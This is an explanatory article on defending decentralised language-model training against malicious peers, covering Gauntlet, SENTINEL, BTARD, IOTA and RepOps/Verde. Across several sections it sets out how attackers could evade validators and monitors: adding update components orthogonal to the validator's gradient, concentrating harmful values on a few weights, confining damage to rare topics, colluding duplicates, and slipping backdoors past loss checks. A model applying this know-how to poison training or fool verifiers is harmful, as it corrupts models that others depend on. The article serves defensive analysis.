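Normalisation stops a peer from sending an enormous update, but it doesn't show whether the update is useful, and repeating all of the peer's local steps to check takes too long. Gauntlet, a system built by Lidin and colleagues, uses a quicker test. A validator applies one peer's update to its own copy of the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting text.

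For an update Δ and a random batch of training text D, the score is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)

where L is the loss, θ the shared weights and β the size of the trial step. If the loss is 3.000 before the update and 2.998 after it, the score is 0.002. The same update with its signs reversed would raise the loss and score about −0.002. The trial step is smaller than the one used in training, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. With larger steps, Lidin and colleagues more often got negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

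*Zeno* (2018) used this idea before Gauntlet. It ranks gradients by how much they are likely to lower the loss, with a penalty for large ones. Unlike the median and Krum, Zeno and Gauntlet can detect a bad update even when most of the others are bad too, because the validator has its own text to test each update on.

### Ranking peers from a few tests

The validator cannot test every update in every round. Raw LossScores are also hard to compare across rounds, since a peer that works in exactly the same way can score very differently in two adjacent rounds. But Lidin and colleagues found that the ranking of peers within a round was informative, and that peers who processed more data tended to rank higher.

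In each round, the validator therefore picks a few peers at random, ranks them by LossScore, and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Much as in chess, a peer's rating rises when it beats others, and rises more when those others are highly rated. The resulting LossRating lets the validator compare two peers that it has never tested in the same round.

A ranking does not record how far apart the scores are. Two peers with the same rating could each come last in a group of five, one with an update that would wreck the model and the other with a decent update slightly worse than four good ones. If their opponents were equally strong, both ratings would fall by the same amount. Lidin and colleagues expect highly negative scores to get malicious peers downgraded quickly, but a rating based on order alone does not reflect how negative a score was.

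### Checking for copied work

Every peer's update is public, because the other peers have to download it. A peer could skip the training, copy a good update, and upload it under its own name before the deadline. One operator could also register several names and upload the same file under each. The copies would get the same LossScore as the original.

To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training data in each round. The validator then tests the update on that portion and on random data. A model usually improves more on text it has just trained on, so the validator keeps a running record of which test came out better:

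μ = γ × μ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

Here the sign is +1 or −1, and γ, a number below 1, sets how long the record lasts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an honest peer does better on its assigned data in eight tests out of ten. Its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier has not trained on its assigned data, so it does better on that data in only about half the tests, and its μ usually stays within about 0.23 of zero. These figures are made up, but they show why the validator needs several tests to tell the two apart.

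A more careful cheat could probably get past this. It could copy a good update and add a small one trained on its own assigned data, which would improve its result in the comparison. An operator with ten names could train one update on all ten portions of data and upload it ten times. That update would reflect each portion less strongly, which might lower μ, but the published formulas include no direct comparison between peers' updates that would expose the duplicates.

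### Deadlines, synchronisation and selection

The validator also runs cheaper checks on a larger group of peers. Each update must arrive during the *put window*, a short period at the end of the round, and must have the right format. Peers also send two weights from each of the model's tensors (arrays of weights), and the validator compares these with its own:

SyncScore = (sum of |validator's weight − peer's weight|) / (α × N)

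where N is the number of weights sent and α the learning rate. Because of DeMo's sign step, every weight moves by α in each round, so the score roughly counts how many rounds out of step a peer is. The limit is 3. That allows more than three missed rounds, since a weight that moves up and then down ends up where it started. If the moves were random, the score would reach 3 after about 14 rounds. The check also shows only that a peer knows the right weights, and a malicious peer can know them and still send a false update.

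Failing any of these checks multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures reduce it to less than a quarter. The validator then calculates

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

and the 15 peers with the highest scores contribute to the next update. The cheap checks always include the current top 15. This helps against a cheat that Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated profile of the project, calls "free-riding": a peer does good work for a while, then switches off its machine and lives on its reputation.

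### Comparison with recomputation

Gauntlet's validator checks whether a peer's update is useful, whereas BTARD's validators check whether the peer did the work it was supposed to do. With local steps, checking usefulness is much easier because it requires only the shared weights, the update and some text, not the peer's private optimiser state. Small rounding differences between machines don't matter, because they barely change the loss. The validator measures the loss four times per peer, before and after the update on both sets of data. This takes only forward passes over small batches, which is far less work than repeating the peer's round.

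The method requires all peers to hold the same model. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues let the peers' copies diverge somewhat, and then could not easily tell whether a difference in scores came from the updates or from differences between the copies.

A disadvantage of letting peers improve on the prescribed procedure is that nobody else knows what they did. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-weight run, the organisers could only estimate how many tokens the model had trained on, because peers sent nothing but pseudo-gradients. When the organisers noticed that peers had become faster, they shortened the time allowed for each round. A peer could also add text of its choice to its assigned data, and nobody could tell from the score what that text was.

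The score also rewards immediate progress, which doesn't always mean good training. For instance, lowering the learning rate often makes the loss drop quickly but slows later learning. Lidin and colleagues say participants may have tuned their settings to "instantaneously improve loss" and present this as a success of the incentives, but it could also be a weakness if the gains are short-lived.

### The run with 1.2 billion weights

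The first live run, Templar-1B, lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The validators tested five peers per round. The organisers supplied a training script that processed about 400,000 tokens per peer per round, and made the rounds long enough for a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, to process more. Learn Bittensor reports that about 200 GPUs took part and that each round lasted 84 seconds, which would make the whole run about 19 days long.

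For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of the same size with AdamW, using 15 peers and the standard 400,000 tokens each. The open run's loss fell faster in the first half. At the end, the two models were about equal on three standard tests:

| Test | Open run | AdamW baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.4 | 71.9 |
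| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 59.2 | 58.9 |

This comparison is per round, not per token. The baseline used 120 billion tokens, and the open run used between 100 and 200 billion. If the figure was near the top of that range, the open run needed much more data to reach the same result. The run shows that paid strangers can train a normal model of this size under Gauntlet, but how much Gauntlet protected the model is unknown because there was no similar run without it.

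### Changes for the Covenant run

*Covenant-72B* keeps the main parts of Gauntlet, including the LossScore, the OpenSkill ranking and the test on assigned data. It raises the maximum number of contributors from 15 to 20. Covenant AI also revised the rewards because peers sometimes fell out of sync or uploaded at the wrong time.

SparseLoCo has no sign step, so weights no longer all move by the same amount and the original SyncScore would not count missed rounds. The validator still checks synchronisation, but the paper gives no new formula.

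In this run, the data assigned to different peers could overlap, which probably weakens the test for duplicates, since two names with the same data could upload the same update and both pass. Selection was also not very strict. On average, about 24 peers submitted updates each round and about 17 were selected, so an attacker only had to do better than the bottom third.

### Which attacks lower the score

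The formulas suggest how different kinds of bad update would fare in the first run:

| What the peer sends | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Its true gradient reversed | The LossScore turns negative |
| Random numbers | The LossScore is near zero or slightly negative, so honest peers rank higher |
| An update based on old weights | The LossScore falls, and the synchronisation check may fail |
| An exact copy of another peer's update | The LossScore stays high, but μ drifts towards zero |
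| A good update multiplied by a million | The LossScore does not change |
| A good update with a harmful change to a rare topic | The LossScore hardly changes |
| A good update with a backdoor | The LossScore hardly changes |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour will escape their scoring, and simple calculus shows how much room there is. For a small step, the LossScore is approximately

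β × ⟨g, Δ⟩

where g is the gradient on the validator's text and ⟨ ⟩ is the inner product. An attacker can add any vector b to a good update, and as long as b is at right angles to g, the score stays about the same. In a model with a billion weights, there are a billion minus one independent directions at right angles to g. Most of them do nothing interesting, but an attacker can search for one that does.

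In practice, a loss test can miss harm confined to rare topics. Suppose an update raises the loss by 1, a large increase, on one text in 10,000. The average loss rises by only 0.0001. If the validator tests the update on 100 texts, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is affected. A larger test batch would be more likely to include an affected text, but the harm would still be a tiny part of the average, and the validator would have to know what to look for.

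Another gap in the published algorithm is that its loss test doesn't account for the size of an update. Before testing an update, the validator replaces each number in it with +1 or −1, to match what happens in training. Multiplying a whole update by a million changes none of its signs, so its loss score stays the same, although Lidin and colleagues say that badly scaled updates will often get poor scores. Only normalisation protects the average from such updates.

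An attacker could still exploit the fact that the test counts every number equally, while larger numbers count for more in the average. The attacker could send tiny numbers with the correct signs for nearly all the weights, and put almost the whole permitted length into harmful values for a few. Suppose 14 honest peers each spread a length of 1 evenly over all the weights. Ignoring compression, an attacker with the same length can outweigh all of them together on one weight in 196 (14²), even if they agree perfectly. That is about 6 million weights in this model, but only half a per cent of the update in the test, so the score may remain good. The Covenant run had no sign step, so its test should be closer to the average.

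### What one bad update can do

The other weakness Lidin and colleagues concede is that a single bad update can do harm before its sender loses its place. This seems to have caused trouble in practice. According to Learn Bittensor, someone discovered one Christmas Day that very large pseudo-gradient values could disrupt the entire subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem. The profile doesn't give the year or describe what happened to the model, and a limited search found no first-hand account.

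With normalisation, one ordinary-sized bad update among 15 probably does little general damage, but its sender may be able to send many more. The validator selects contributors by their accumulated scores, so a peer that has built up a high rating can start sending harmful updates and stay in the top 15 for some time. Even if the validator tests a harmful update in the same round, the update can enter the average if its sender's rating stays high enough.

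If each of the 200 GPUs belonged to a separate peer, a given peer would have a 5/200, or 2.5 per cent, chance of being tested in each round. An attacker would then send 40 updates on average before its first test, over about 56 minutes, and coming last once might not be enough to remove it. The checks that need little compute would not help, because the attacker can stay synchronised and upload on time. In the Covenant run, which had about 24 active peers, testing five per round would have cut the wait to about five rounds. Those rounds took 21 minutes each, so the wait would still have been over an hour and a half.

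### The leading validator and the cloud provider

Gauntlet lets anyone contribute updates, but one validator decides which ones count. Several validators score the peers, and Bittensor combines their scores to work out payments, but the validator with the most stake publishes the list of contributors. It also stores the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that new or restarted peers download. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and say later versions could distribute these jobs.

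A dishonest validator in this position could put its accomplices on the list or give newcomers an altered model. Honest peers could notice, because the updates are public and they can run the same tests. But the synchronisation check that keeps honest peers together also penalises them for disagreeing with the validator. A peer that refused to follow the list would end up with different weights from the validator's, fail the check and lose its rewards.

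The validator can also break down. Covenant AI reports that its validator had problems such as running out of memory because of the model's size, and that this could put participants out of sync. In the first run, the sign step made recovery easier. A returning peer could load an older checkpoint and replay the stored updates, each needing only about one bit per weight. For 1.2 billion weights, that is about 150 megabytes per round, compared with 4.8 gigabytes for a full copy at four bytes per weight.

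All updates pass through commercial cloud storage, which Cloudflare provided for the Covenant run. Each peer creates a storage folder, called a bucket, and publishes the key for reading it on the blockchain. Using cloud storage avoids the difficulty of connecting home computers directly through firewalls, and the provider's timestamps show whether an update arrived in the put window. Replacing a file after the deadline would normally give it a new timestamp. But an outage at the provider would interrupt the run, and the provider could exclude a peer by closing its account, even if the validator had scored its updates highly.

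### Tests of Gauntlet

Lidin and colleagues simulated three peers, none of which tried to deceive the validator. One followed the standard procedure, one processed twice as much data, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. Individual LossScores fluctuated, but the peer with more data soon had the highest rating and the peer with the outdated model had the lowest.

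A limited search found no published experiment in which attackers tried to beat Gauntlet's scoring, in simulation or in a live run. The experiments in *SENTINEL* are closer to the test Gauntlet would need. In them, six randomly chosen machines began sending harmful gradients in a coordinated attack after a warm-up period. A test of Gauntlet would also have to include attackers who know the scoring formula and earn a good rating before attacking.

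The live runs provide some evidence, because they paid real money, which gave people a reason to look for weaknesses. But participants had to keep scoring well to be paid, and the cheats that Learn Bittensor describes, such as copying and free-riding, are mostly ways of earning more for less work. A saboteur who wanted to change the model without lowering its test results would have had no reason to draw attention to the change.

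## What can a peer do that holds only some of the model's layers?

BTARD and Gauntlet require every peer to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part, but it also gives malicious peers new ways to attack. A peer can send false activations to the next stage. During the backward pass, it can send the previous stage false *activation gradients*, which measure how the loss would change if the activations changed. It can also send false weight gradients to the other peers in its own stage. In Pluralis's public run, newcomers downloaded their stage's weights from an existing peer, and a malicious peer could have sent them altered weights.

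### SWARM's random routes

A fixed pipeline stops when one peer disconnects. SWARM, a 2023 design, avoids this by having several peers hold each stage. Machines called *trainers* send each batch through the model. At every stage they pick one of the available peers, partly at random, and give faster peers more work. If a peer disappears, the trainer sends its batch to another peer in the same stage. When a stage runs short of peers, SWARM moves some over from other stages, and they download the weights they need.

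A peer that holds only some of the layers can help train a model that is too large for one volunteer. According to Snewin, each layer's data in the Pluralis run took up 2.4 gigabytes, so a peer holding all 32 layers would have needed about 77 gigabytes. SWARM's developers trained a model whose layers shared 1 billion weights; without sharing, it would have had about 13 billion. They used modest T4 GPUs that the cloud provider could take back at any time, on connections slower than 200 megabits per second.

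Trainers in the Pluralis run ranked peers by how quickly they returned a batch, which doesn't show whether the answer was right. A peer that returned zeros without computing anything would be very fast and could get extra work. SWARM originally sent work to newcomers first, to measure their speed. Pluralis moved newcomers to the back of the queue because slow machines that kept joining and leaving held up the run. The change should also slow down attackers who return under new names.

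### How one false message spreads

The median, Krum and CenteredClip compare several versions of the same quantity. Peers in different stages compute different things, and peers in the same stage work on different texts, so their activations should differ. The median of the activations for eight texts would not be correct for any of them.

Peers in the same stage can still combine their weight gradients with a robust rule. But this assumes that honest peers send good gradients, and a peer that receives false activations will honestly compute a bad one. Suppose a pipeline has 12 stages open to volunteers, a quarter of the peers in each stage cheat on every batch, and trainers choose routes at random. The chance that a batch meets no cheat is

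0.75¹² = 0.03

Although three-quarters of the peers in every stage are honest, 97 per cent of batches pass through at least one malicious peer by the end of the pipeline. Most batches would avoid malicious peers only if those peers made up less than 5.6 per cent of each stage.

False activations generally do more harm than false activation gradients. A false activation affects every later stage in the forward pass and then every stage's gradients in the backward pass, whereas a false activation gradient affects only earlier stages. *SENTINEL* adds that activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, so falsifying them can do more damage. In its tests, attackers who sent zeros instead of activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76, about the loss from guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Attackers who sent zeros instead of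 activation gradients raised it only to 3.94.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

In *Position* (2024), the conference version of their 2023 paper, Lu, Dai and colleagues tested two attacks on six-machine pipelines that were fine-tuning existing language models. In the forward attack, one malicious stage reverses the sign of its activations. In the backward attack, it replaces activation gradients with random noise. At an attack rate of 70 per cent, the forward attack raised the perplexity of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 40 to 2,504 on Wikipedia text, and the backward attack raised it to 788. At 30 per cent, perplexity was 56 under the forward attack and 25 under the backward attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the last figure is better than the unattacked model's 40 because the unattacked model had overfitted its training text. This makes the smaller differences hard to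 interpret, but both attacks clearly did severe damage at the higher rate.

Their defence has each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers. Stage 5, for example, receives the input and output of stage 4, runs the input through its copy of stage 4, and compares the result with the output. Stage 4 could try to evade this check by sending an invented input with a matching output, so stage 3 also sends its output directly to stage 5, which checks that stage 4 used it.

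Lu and colleagues argue logically that this detects tampering with certainty, but they do not test the claim separately. Their attacker controls only one stage. An attacker who controlled both stages 4 and 5 could keep stage 5 from raising the alarm. The check also requires exact equality, so rounding differences between honest GPUs could set off false alarms.

An alarm from stage 5 does not show which stage is at fault. Stage 4 may have sent a false result, stage 5 may have raised a false alarm, or stage 3 may have sent different outputs to the two of them. Lu and colleagues therefore add a trusted central server that passes on all the messages, so only stage 4 or stage 5 can be at fault. The server skips both for that step and sends stage 3's output to stage 6. In most of the training steps they recorded, this gave a lower loss than restarting the step.

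This requires each peer to store and run about twice as many layers on the forward pass. Without the central server, each peer also sends three sets of activations instead of one. *SENTINEL* estimates that duplicating all the work would halve a run's speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second, because half the peers would be checking the other half. The paper did not measure this slowdown.

### Comparing messages with a moving average

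SENTINEL, which researchers at Pluralis published in March 2026, checks every message without repeating any work. Trusted machines called *verifiers* sit between the stages, and all activations and activation gradients pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a moving average of the activations:

mₜ = β × mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × (average of the stage's activations at step t)

It keeps another for the activation gradients. In most tests β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the averages covered roughly the last ten and five steps. The verifier does not replace activations with this average on the forward pass. It uses the average as a reference for what the stage's output normally looks like, and measures how far each new message lies from it in four ways:

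- The *mean absolute difference* is the average gap between matching numbers.
- The *normalised Euclidean distance* is the average squared gap after rescaling both vectors to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
- The *sign flip ratio* is the share of numbers whose sign differs from the reference.
- The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both vectors onto random directions and compares how their values are distributed.

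Suppose the reference is (1, −1, 2, 1) and an honest peer sends (2, −1, 3, 1). The mean absolute difference is 0.5 and no signs differ. If the peer doubles its message, the mean absolute difference rises to 2.25, but the sign flip ratio stays at zero and the normalised distance does not change. If the peer instead negates its message, every sign differs.

The verifier flags a message if any of the four distances is out of range. In tests against a mixture of attacks, the final loss was 3.83 with all four distances, 3.88 with the mean absolute difference alone, and between 6.3 and 10.3 with each of the other three alone.

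To set the range, the verifier looks at unflagged messages from the last 100 steps. For each measure, it finds the distances below which a quarter, a half and three-quarters of them fall (q₁, q₂ and q₃). It then flags a new distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

The multiplier k usually starts at 1.5 for activations and 3 for activation gradients, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms near a chosen rate. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for a stage's activations, the acceptable range is initially 0.2 to 0.8. The lower limit catches a lazy peer that sends a copy of the moving average, since its distance would be zero.

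SENTINEL needs the history because honest activations vary so much from text to text. With β set to zero, which removes the history, it still caught all the attackers who sent old activations, but only 23 per cent of the peers it banned were malicious, and the loss rose to 6.25. Setting β to 0.6 or 0.99 worked well.

### Tracing a fault to its first stage

If stage 4 sends false activations, the outputs of stages 5, 6 and 7 will probably look anomalous too, and a verifier that judged each stage separately could ban three honest peers. So when a SENTINEL verifier flags a peer, it sends a warning to the verifiers of later stages, which ignore anomalies in that batch and leave the batch out of their moving averages. For false activation gradients, the warnings go to the verifiers of earlier stages.

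Without the peers noticing, the verifiers let the batch finish the forward pass, then replace its activation gradients with the moving average during the backward pass. This keeps the update at a normal size, although the replacement has little to do with the text in that batch. The researchers saw no effect on the training curves.

Tracing works only if the verifier at the first affected stage detects the error. A small error can grow as it passes through later layers and exceed the detection limit only several stages later, where the verifier will blame an honest peer. SENTINEL protects honest peers from a single mistake of this kind by banning a peer only after repeated flags, unless one deviation is extreme.

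### Results and missed attacks

Most of the tests used a model with 0.6 billion weights and 16 stages, each with eight peers. Two of the eight peers in each open stage were malicious, and a quarter of all the malicious peers attacked at the same time. Training lasted 5,000 steps. The table below gives results on one dataset, where the final loss without an attack was 3.82. The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of banned peers who were malicious, with *recall*, the share of malicious peers who were banned:

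F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Attack | F1 (%) | Average steps until ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100 | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: signs reversed | 100 | 6.4 | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations: 100 steps old | 94 | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: subtle noise | 100 | 6.5 | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients: random values | 100 | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
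| Gradients: subtle noise | 88 | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: signs reversed | 0 | never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0 | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The "subtle noise" attack adapts the method of Baruch and colleagues, in which attackers keep their values within the normal spread of honest ones. It worked poorly against SENTINEL when attackers used it on activations.

SENTINEL failed to catch any peer that reversed its activation gradients, even though this is one of the simplest attacks. Honest activation gradients probably point in such different directions from one text to the next that the moving average used as the reference is close to zero. A gradient and its opposite would then be about equally far from the reference.

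The undetected attacks in *SENTINEL* did not make training collapse, but they left the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means a perplexity about 19 per cent higher. The paper describes the harm as limited, but an attacker could flip a few signs to make a run's results disappointing without causing alarm.

The paper also proves that if attackers stay within fixed limits, training still gets within a bounded distance of a solution, and that tighter limits shrink this distance. The bound depends on how much later stages can amplify an error. If ten later stages could each increase an error by half, it could grow 58-fold. SENTINEL's actual limits also change, and attackers may be able to shift them. If three of a stage's eight peers were malicious and always sent messages just inside the limit, they would supply more than a quarter of the distances and could raise q₃, which widens the range.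 The adjustment of k might counteract this, but the researchers did not test this attack.

The SENTINEL experiments include one attacker that knows how the detection works. This attacker kept its own moving average and sent messages based on it, with some noise and a steady drift towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every such peer. This may be an easy case, because a message built from an average lacks the variation of real activations. A harder test would be an attacker that computes its activations honestly and adds a small constant bias.

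When three of every eight peers were malicious and each attacked in a randomly chosen way, the F1 score for detecting attackers was between 87 and 90 per cent on three datasets. On the first dataset, the percentages correspond to banning 36 of the 39 attackers and seven honest peers. The final loss was still within 0.01 of the loss in an unattacked run.

Results were more mixed at larger scale. When 256 peers trained the same model, SENTINEL missed about three-quarters of the peers that added noise to their activations. With a 1.2-billion-weight model and attackers that sent old activations, it banned five honest peers for every three malicious ones.

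The largest model had 4 billion weights and was trained by 176 peers, which the researchers simulated on eight H100 GPUs. SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the attackers, for an F1 of 80 per cent, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Training used only about 490 million tokens, whereas Sarfi and colleagues used 20 times as much text for a model an eighth of the size. The test therefore covers only the early part of training, and it is unknown whether the same limits would work later.

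A separate test used SWARM on 128 rented cloud machines in different places, with 32 trainers acting as verifiers. Attackers disrupted training when there was no verification, but SENTINEL prevented this. This is the most realistic of the experiments, although the attackers all followed scripts the researchers had written.

### What SENTINEL takes on trust

The verifiers must be honest, since they see and can alter every message. The researchers expect the organiser to run them on cheap machines without GPUs. At the cloud prices they quote, a verifier costs $0.154 an hour and a machine that can hold one stage of the 4-billion-weight model costs $1.212. At those rates, 128 peers cost about $155 an hour and 32 verifiers about $5.

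The peers running the first stage and the last two also have to be honest. They handle the training text and compute the loss, so an attacker among them could feed in false data or labels before verifiers had anything to check.

Training must start with only honest peers so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like. In the tests, this took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps. For a 40-layer model, the researchers suggest that the organiser start with 40 machines of its own, then admit 280 volunteers, and keep its own machines running throughout in case the volunteers leave. This requires enough hardware to run one complete copy of the model.

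SENTINEL further assumes that less than half of each stage is malicious, which is harder to ensure than an honest majority overall. The researchers propose assigning peers to stages at random, and prove that every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious peers is at most

dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of peers in each. With 100 peers in each of 16 stages and ε = 0.05, this allows 528 attackers among 1,600 peers, or 33 per cent. With 16 peers per stage, it allows 19 among 256. With eight peers per stage, as in most of the tests, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

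The formula is conservative, but small stages are still fragile. If each peer has a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, a stage of eight has an 11 per cent chance of containing at least four attackers. Across 13 open stages, the chance that at least one does is about 79 per cent. The experiments avoided this problem by placing exactly two or three attackers in each open stage, which a public run could not do. Snewin reports that stages in the Pluralis run had far fewer than 50 to 100 peers.

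A stage with a malicious majority is especially dangerous because SENTINEL also drops a verifier's flags if they cover more than half of the stage's peers at once. It treats this as a natural shift in training.

SENTINEL first assumes that attackers do not collude, then relaxes this by having some of them attack at the same moment. Detection held up when no more than 60 per cent of the attackers did so, but above that share SENTINEL flagged many more honest peers. This is a narrower form of collusion than BTARD allows, where attackers can share everything they know and cover for one another.

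SENTINEL doesn't check the averaging of weight gradients within a stage, so a peer could send correct activations to the next stage and false weight gradients to the other peers in its own. The researchers ran SENTINEL together with Krum and with Bulyan, and training still worked, with losses of 3.87 and 3.88. But the attackers in that test tampered only with messages between stages, so the results show that the defences are compatible, not that they stop both kinds of attack. The researchers also didn't test backdoors.

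### Could random checks work in a pipeline?

*SENTINEL* dismisses random checks in one sentence, arguing that some attacks can damage training within a few steps. BTARD relies on random checks, and attackers often stayed in its training runs for dozens of steps.

BTARD and pipeline training differ in how much harm an attacker can do before a check finds it. In BTARD, CenteredClip limits the effect of each false gradient until the attacker is caught. A pipeline has no such limit on activations, because the next stage uses whatever it receives. SENTINEL inspects every message and can start replacing the resulting gradients at the first flag, well before it bans the sender.

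Even so, the experiments do not show that random checks would fail. In the unprotected runs, the attackers continued to the end, so nobody knows how well the model would have recovered if a check had removed them after 50 steps. In BTARD's tests, the loss usually recovered. SENTINEL took 71 steps on average to ban peers that flipped the signs of 30 per cent of their activations, and the final loss was only 0.02 higher than without an attack.

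Random checks would have to repeat about a sixth of a run's work to catch a constantly cheating attacker within six steps on average, as SENTINEL often does. But recomputation would also expose the reversed gradients that SENTINEL misses, because it compares a peer's answer with the correct one rather than with a typical one. A checker needs only the weights of one stage and a reliable record of what that stage received.

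### Checks in live pipelines

The company Macrocosmos chose this kind of recomputation for IOTA, a pipeline system on Bittensor that it planned to launch in June 2025. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a central *orchestrator* that assigns peers to layers and directs the run. Peers upload their activations to shared storage, which gives a checker the record it needs.

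IOTA uses local steps between exchanges, so a validator also needs the peer's starting weights and optimiser state. It copies these at a *full synchronisation*, when all the peers in a layer share them. The validator then picks a peer at random, repeats its work until the next full synchronisation, and compares the results. Peers don't know when a validator is watching them. They earn rewards in proportion to the backward passes they complete while being watched, and each reward score expires after a fixed time.

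The validator compares activations by cosine similarity, which tolerates rounding differences but also lets an attacker make some changes undetected. If the threshold were 0.99, for example, a peer could add a false vector 14 per cent as long as the true one and still pass. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a peer that multiplied all its activations by ten would pass unless the validator checked their size separately.

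IOTA has another check for the averaging within a layer. It cuts the weights into one slice for every pair of peers, and both members of a pair average the same slice. With 50 peers there are 1,225 slices, and a peer that returns false averages will disagree with nearly everyone it shares a slice with. Quinque and colleagues say this prevents collusion because peers know only their own assignments, but two accomplices could compare lists to find the slice they share and return the same false average for it. Ten accomplices among 50 peers could do this for 45 slices, or 3.7 per cent of the weights.

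Macrocosmos left another method, CLASP, out of the first release. CLASP relies on batches being routed through peers at random, and records which peers handled each batch and the resulting loss. A peer whose batches have unusually high losses is probably doing something wrong. The published test is a toy simulation of five layers with five peers each, without a real model. In it, a malicious peer raises the average loss by 10 per cent, which is easy to see after a few batches. At the simulation's noise level, detecting a peer that raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent would take thousands of batches.

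Pluralis's public run had less protection because it checked only the integrity of peers' code. Snewin says that stage-level checks should come later. Pluralis has published a design for such checks, called SENTINEL.

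## How can a run tell a malicious peer from a faulty or slow one?

SENTINEL flags a message because it looks unusual, but an honest peer with an overheated graphics card can send unusual messages too. Many attacks look just like an ordinary fault:

| Innocent cause | What the other peers receive | Attack that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A different GPU model | Answers with tiny errors at every step | Small changes that stay within the permitted error |
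| A chip that sometimes miscalculates | Mostly correct answers, with occasional errors | Striking at intervals |
| Missed rounds | Updates based on old weights | Sending old values on purpose |
| Wrong settings | Updates that are too long or too short | Scaling an update on purpose |
| A slow or broken connection | Late answers, or none | Refusing to send data |

A single wrong answer rarely proves malice. A run can still remove some innocent causes, such as rounding, and adjust its penalties to the size and frequency of the errors.

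### Rounding differences between GPUs

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The second result is wrong because −99,999,999 has too many digits for the format and rounds to −100,000,000. GPUs split long sums among many cores, and different GPU models split them differently. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that even one GPU can give different results if the same numbers are arranged differently in its memory.

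These differences are normally too small to affect training, but they matter in BTARD because it compares hashes. Suppose 16 honest peers use two GPU models that round differently, eight of each. A random validator has a different GPU model from its target with probability 8/15, so more than half of all checks would end in a false accusation. All the peers then recompute the target's gradient. Those with the target's GPU model get a matching hash and ban the accuser, while the others get a different hash and ban the target, so the honest peers no longer agree on who is in the run.

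### Accepting small errors

The simplest solution is to accept any answer close enough to the checker's own. But the tolerance has to cover the largest difference between honest machines, so an attacker can submit errors up to that size at every step and still be accepted.

Suppose a checker accepts errors of up to 1 per cent of a gradient's length, and a tenth of the peers add the same false vector of that size to every gradient. In a plain average, the resulting error is 0.1 per cent of the gradient's length, and it accumulates because it always points the same way. If gradients stay about the same length, after 10,000 steps the error has moved the weights as far as ten full steps in the attackers' chosen direction. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it could move them as far as 50 full steps.

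### Making every GPU round the same way

The alternative is to make honest machines produce identical results. RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, does this by fixing the order of operations. In matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, each number in the result is a long sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute many of these sums at once but adds the products within each sum in a fixed order.

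This makes less use of the GPU's ability to work in parallel. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with the standard software, PyTorch:

| Task | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 258% | 312% |
| Training a Llama model, 1 billion weights | 374% | 67% |
| Running the same Llama model | 218% | 58% |

Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 126 per cent longer on an A100 with 80 gigabytes.

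RepOps slows training most on the hardware that volunteers are more likely to have. A T4, the modest GPU that SWARM's developers used, took 4.7 times as long to train the Llama model with RepOps as without it. The true slowdown is probably larger, because both measurements used 32-bit numbers, while large training runs often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The 2025 version of RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, partly because GPUs follow a common standard less consistently at 16 bits.

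That version also guarantees identical results only when each participant uses a single GPU. It does not cover a peer with eight GPUs, as in the Covenant run, or the order in which all-reduce adds up different peers' gradients.

In a run with spot checks, every peer would have to use RepOps all the time, since a validator might repeat any peer's work. Even at the lowest training overhead in the table, this would add 67 per cent to each peer's computing time, far more than the checks took in BTARD's tests.

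Arun and colleagues also discuss a method that takes less computation, which Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024. A peer calculates in 64-bit numbers, rounds the results to 32 bits, and records which way it rounded in borderline cases. A checker with a different GPU uses that record to round the same way. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the record took up 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The method also assumes that hardware differences never affect the digits left after rounding, which nobody can guarantee.

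### Finding the first wrong operation

Once honest machines produce exactly the same results, a checker can settle a dispute without repeating all the work. Verde, the protocol that Arun and colleagues built RepOps for, is designed to do this. A client gives the same training job to two providers and accepts the result if their final hashes match.

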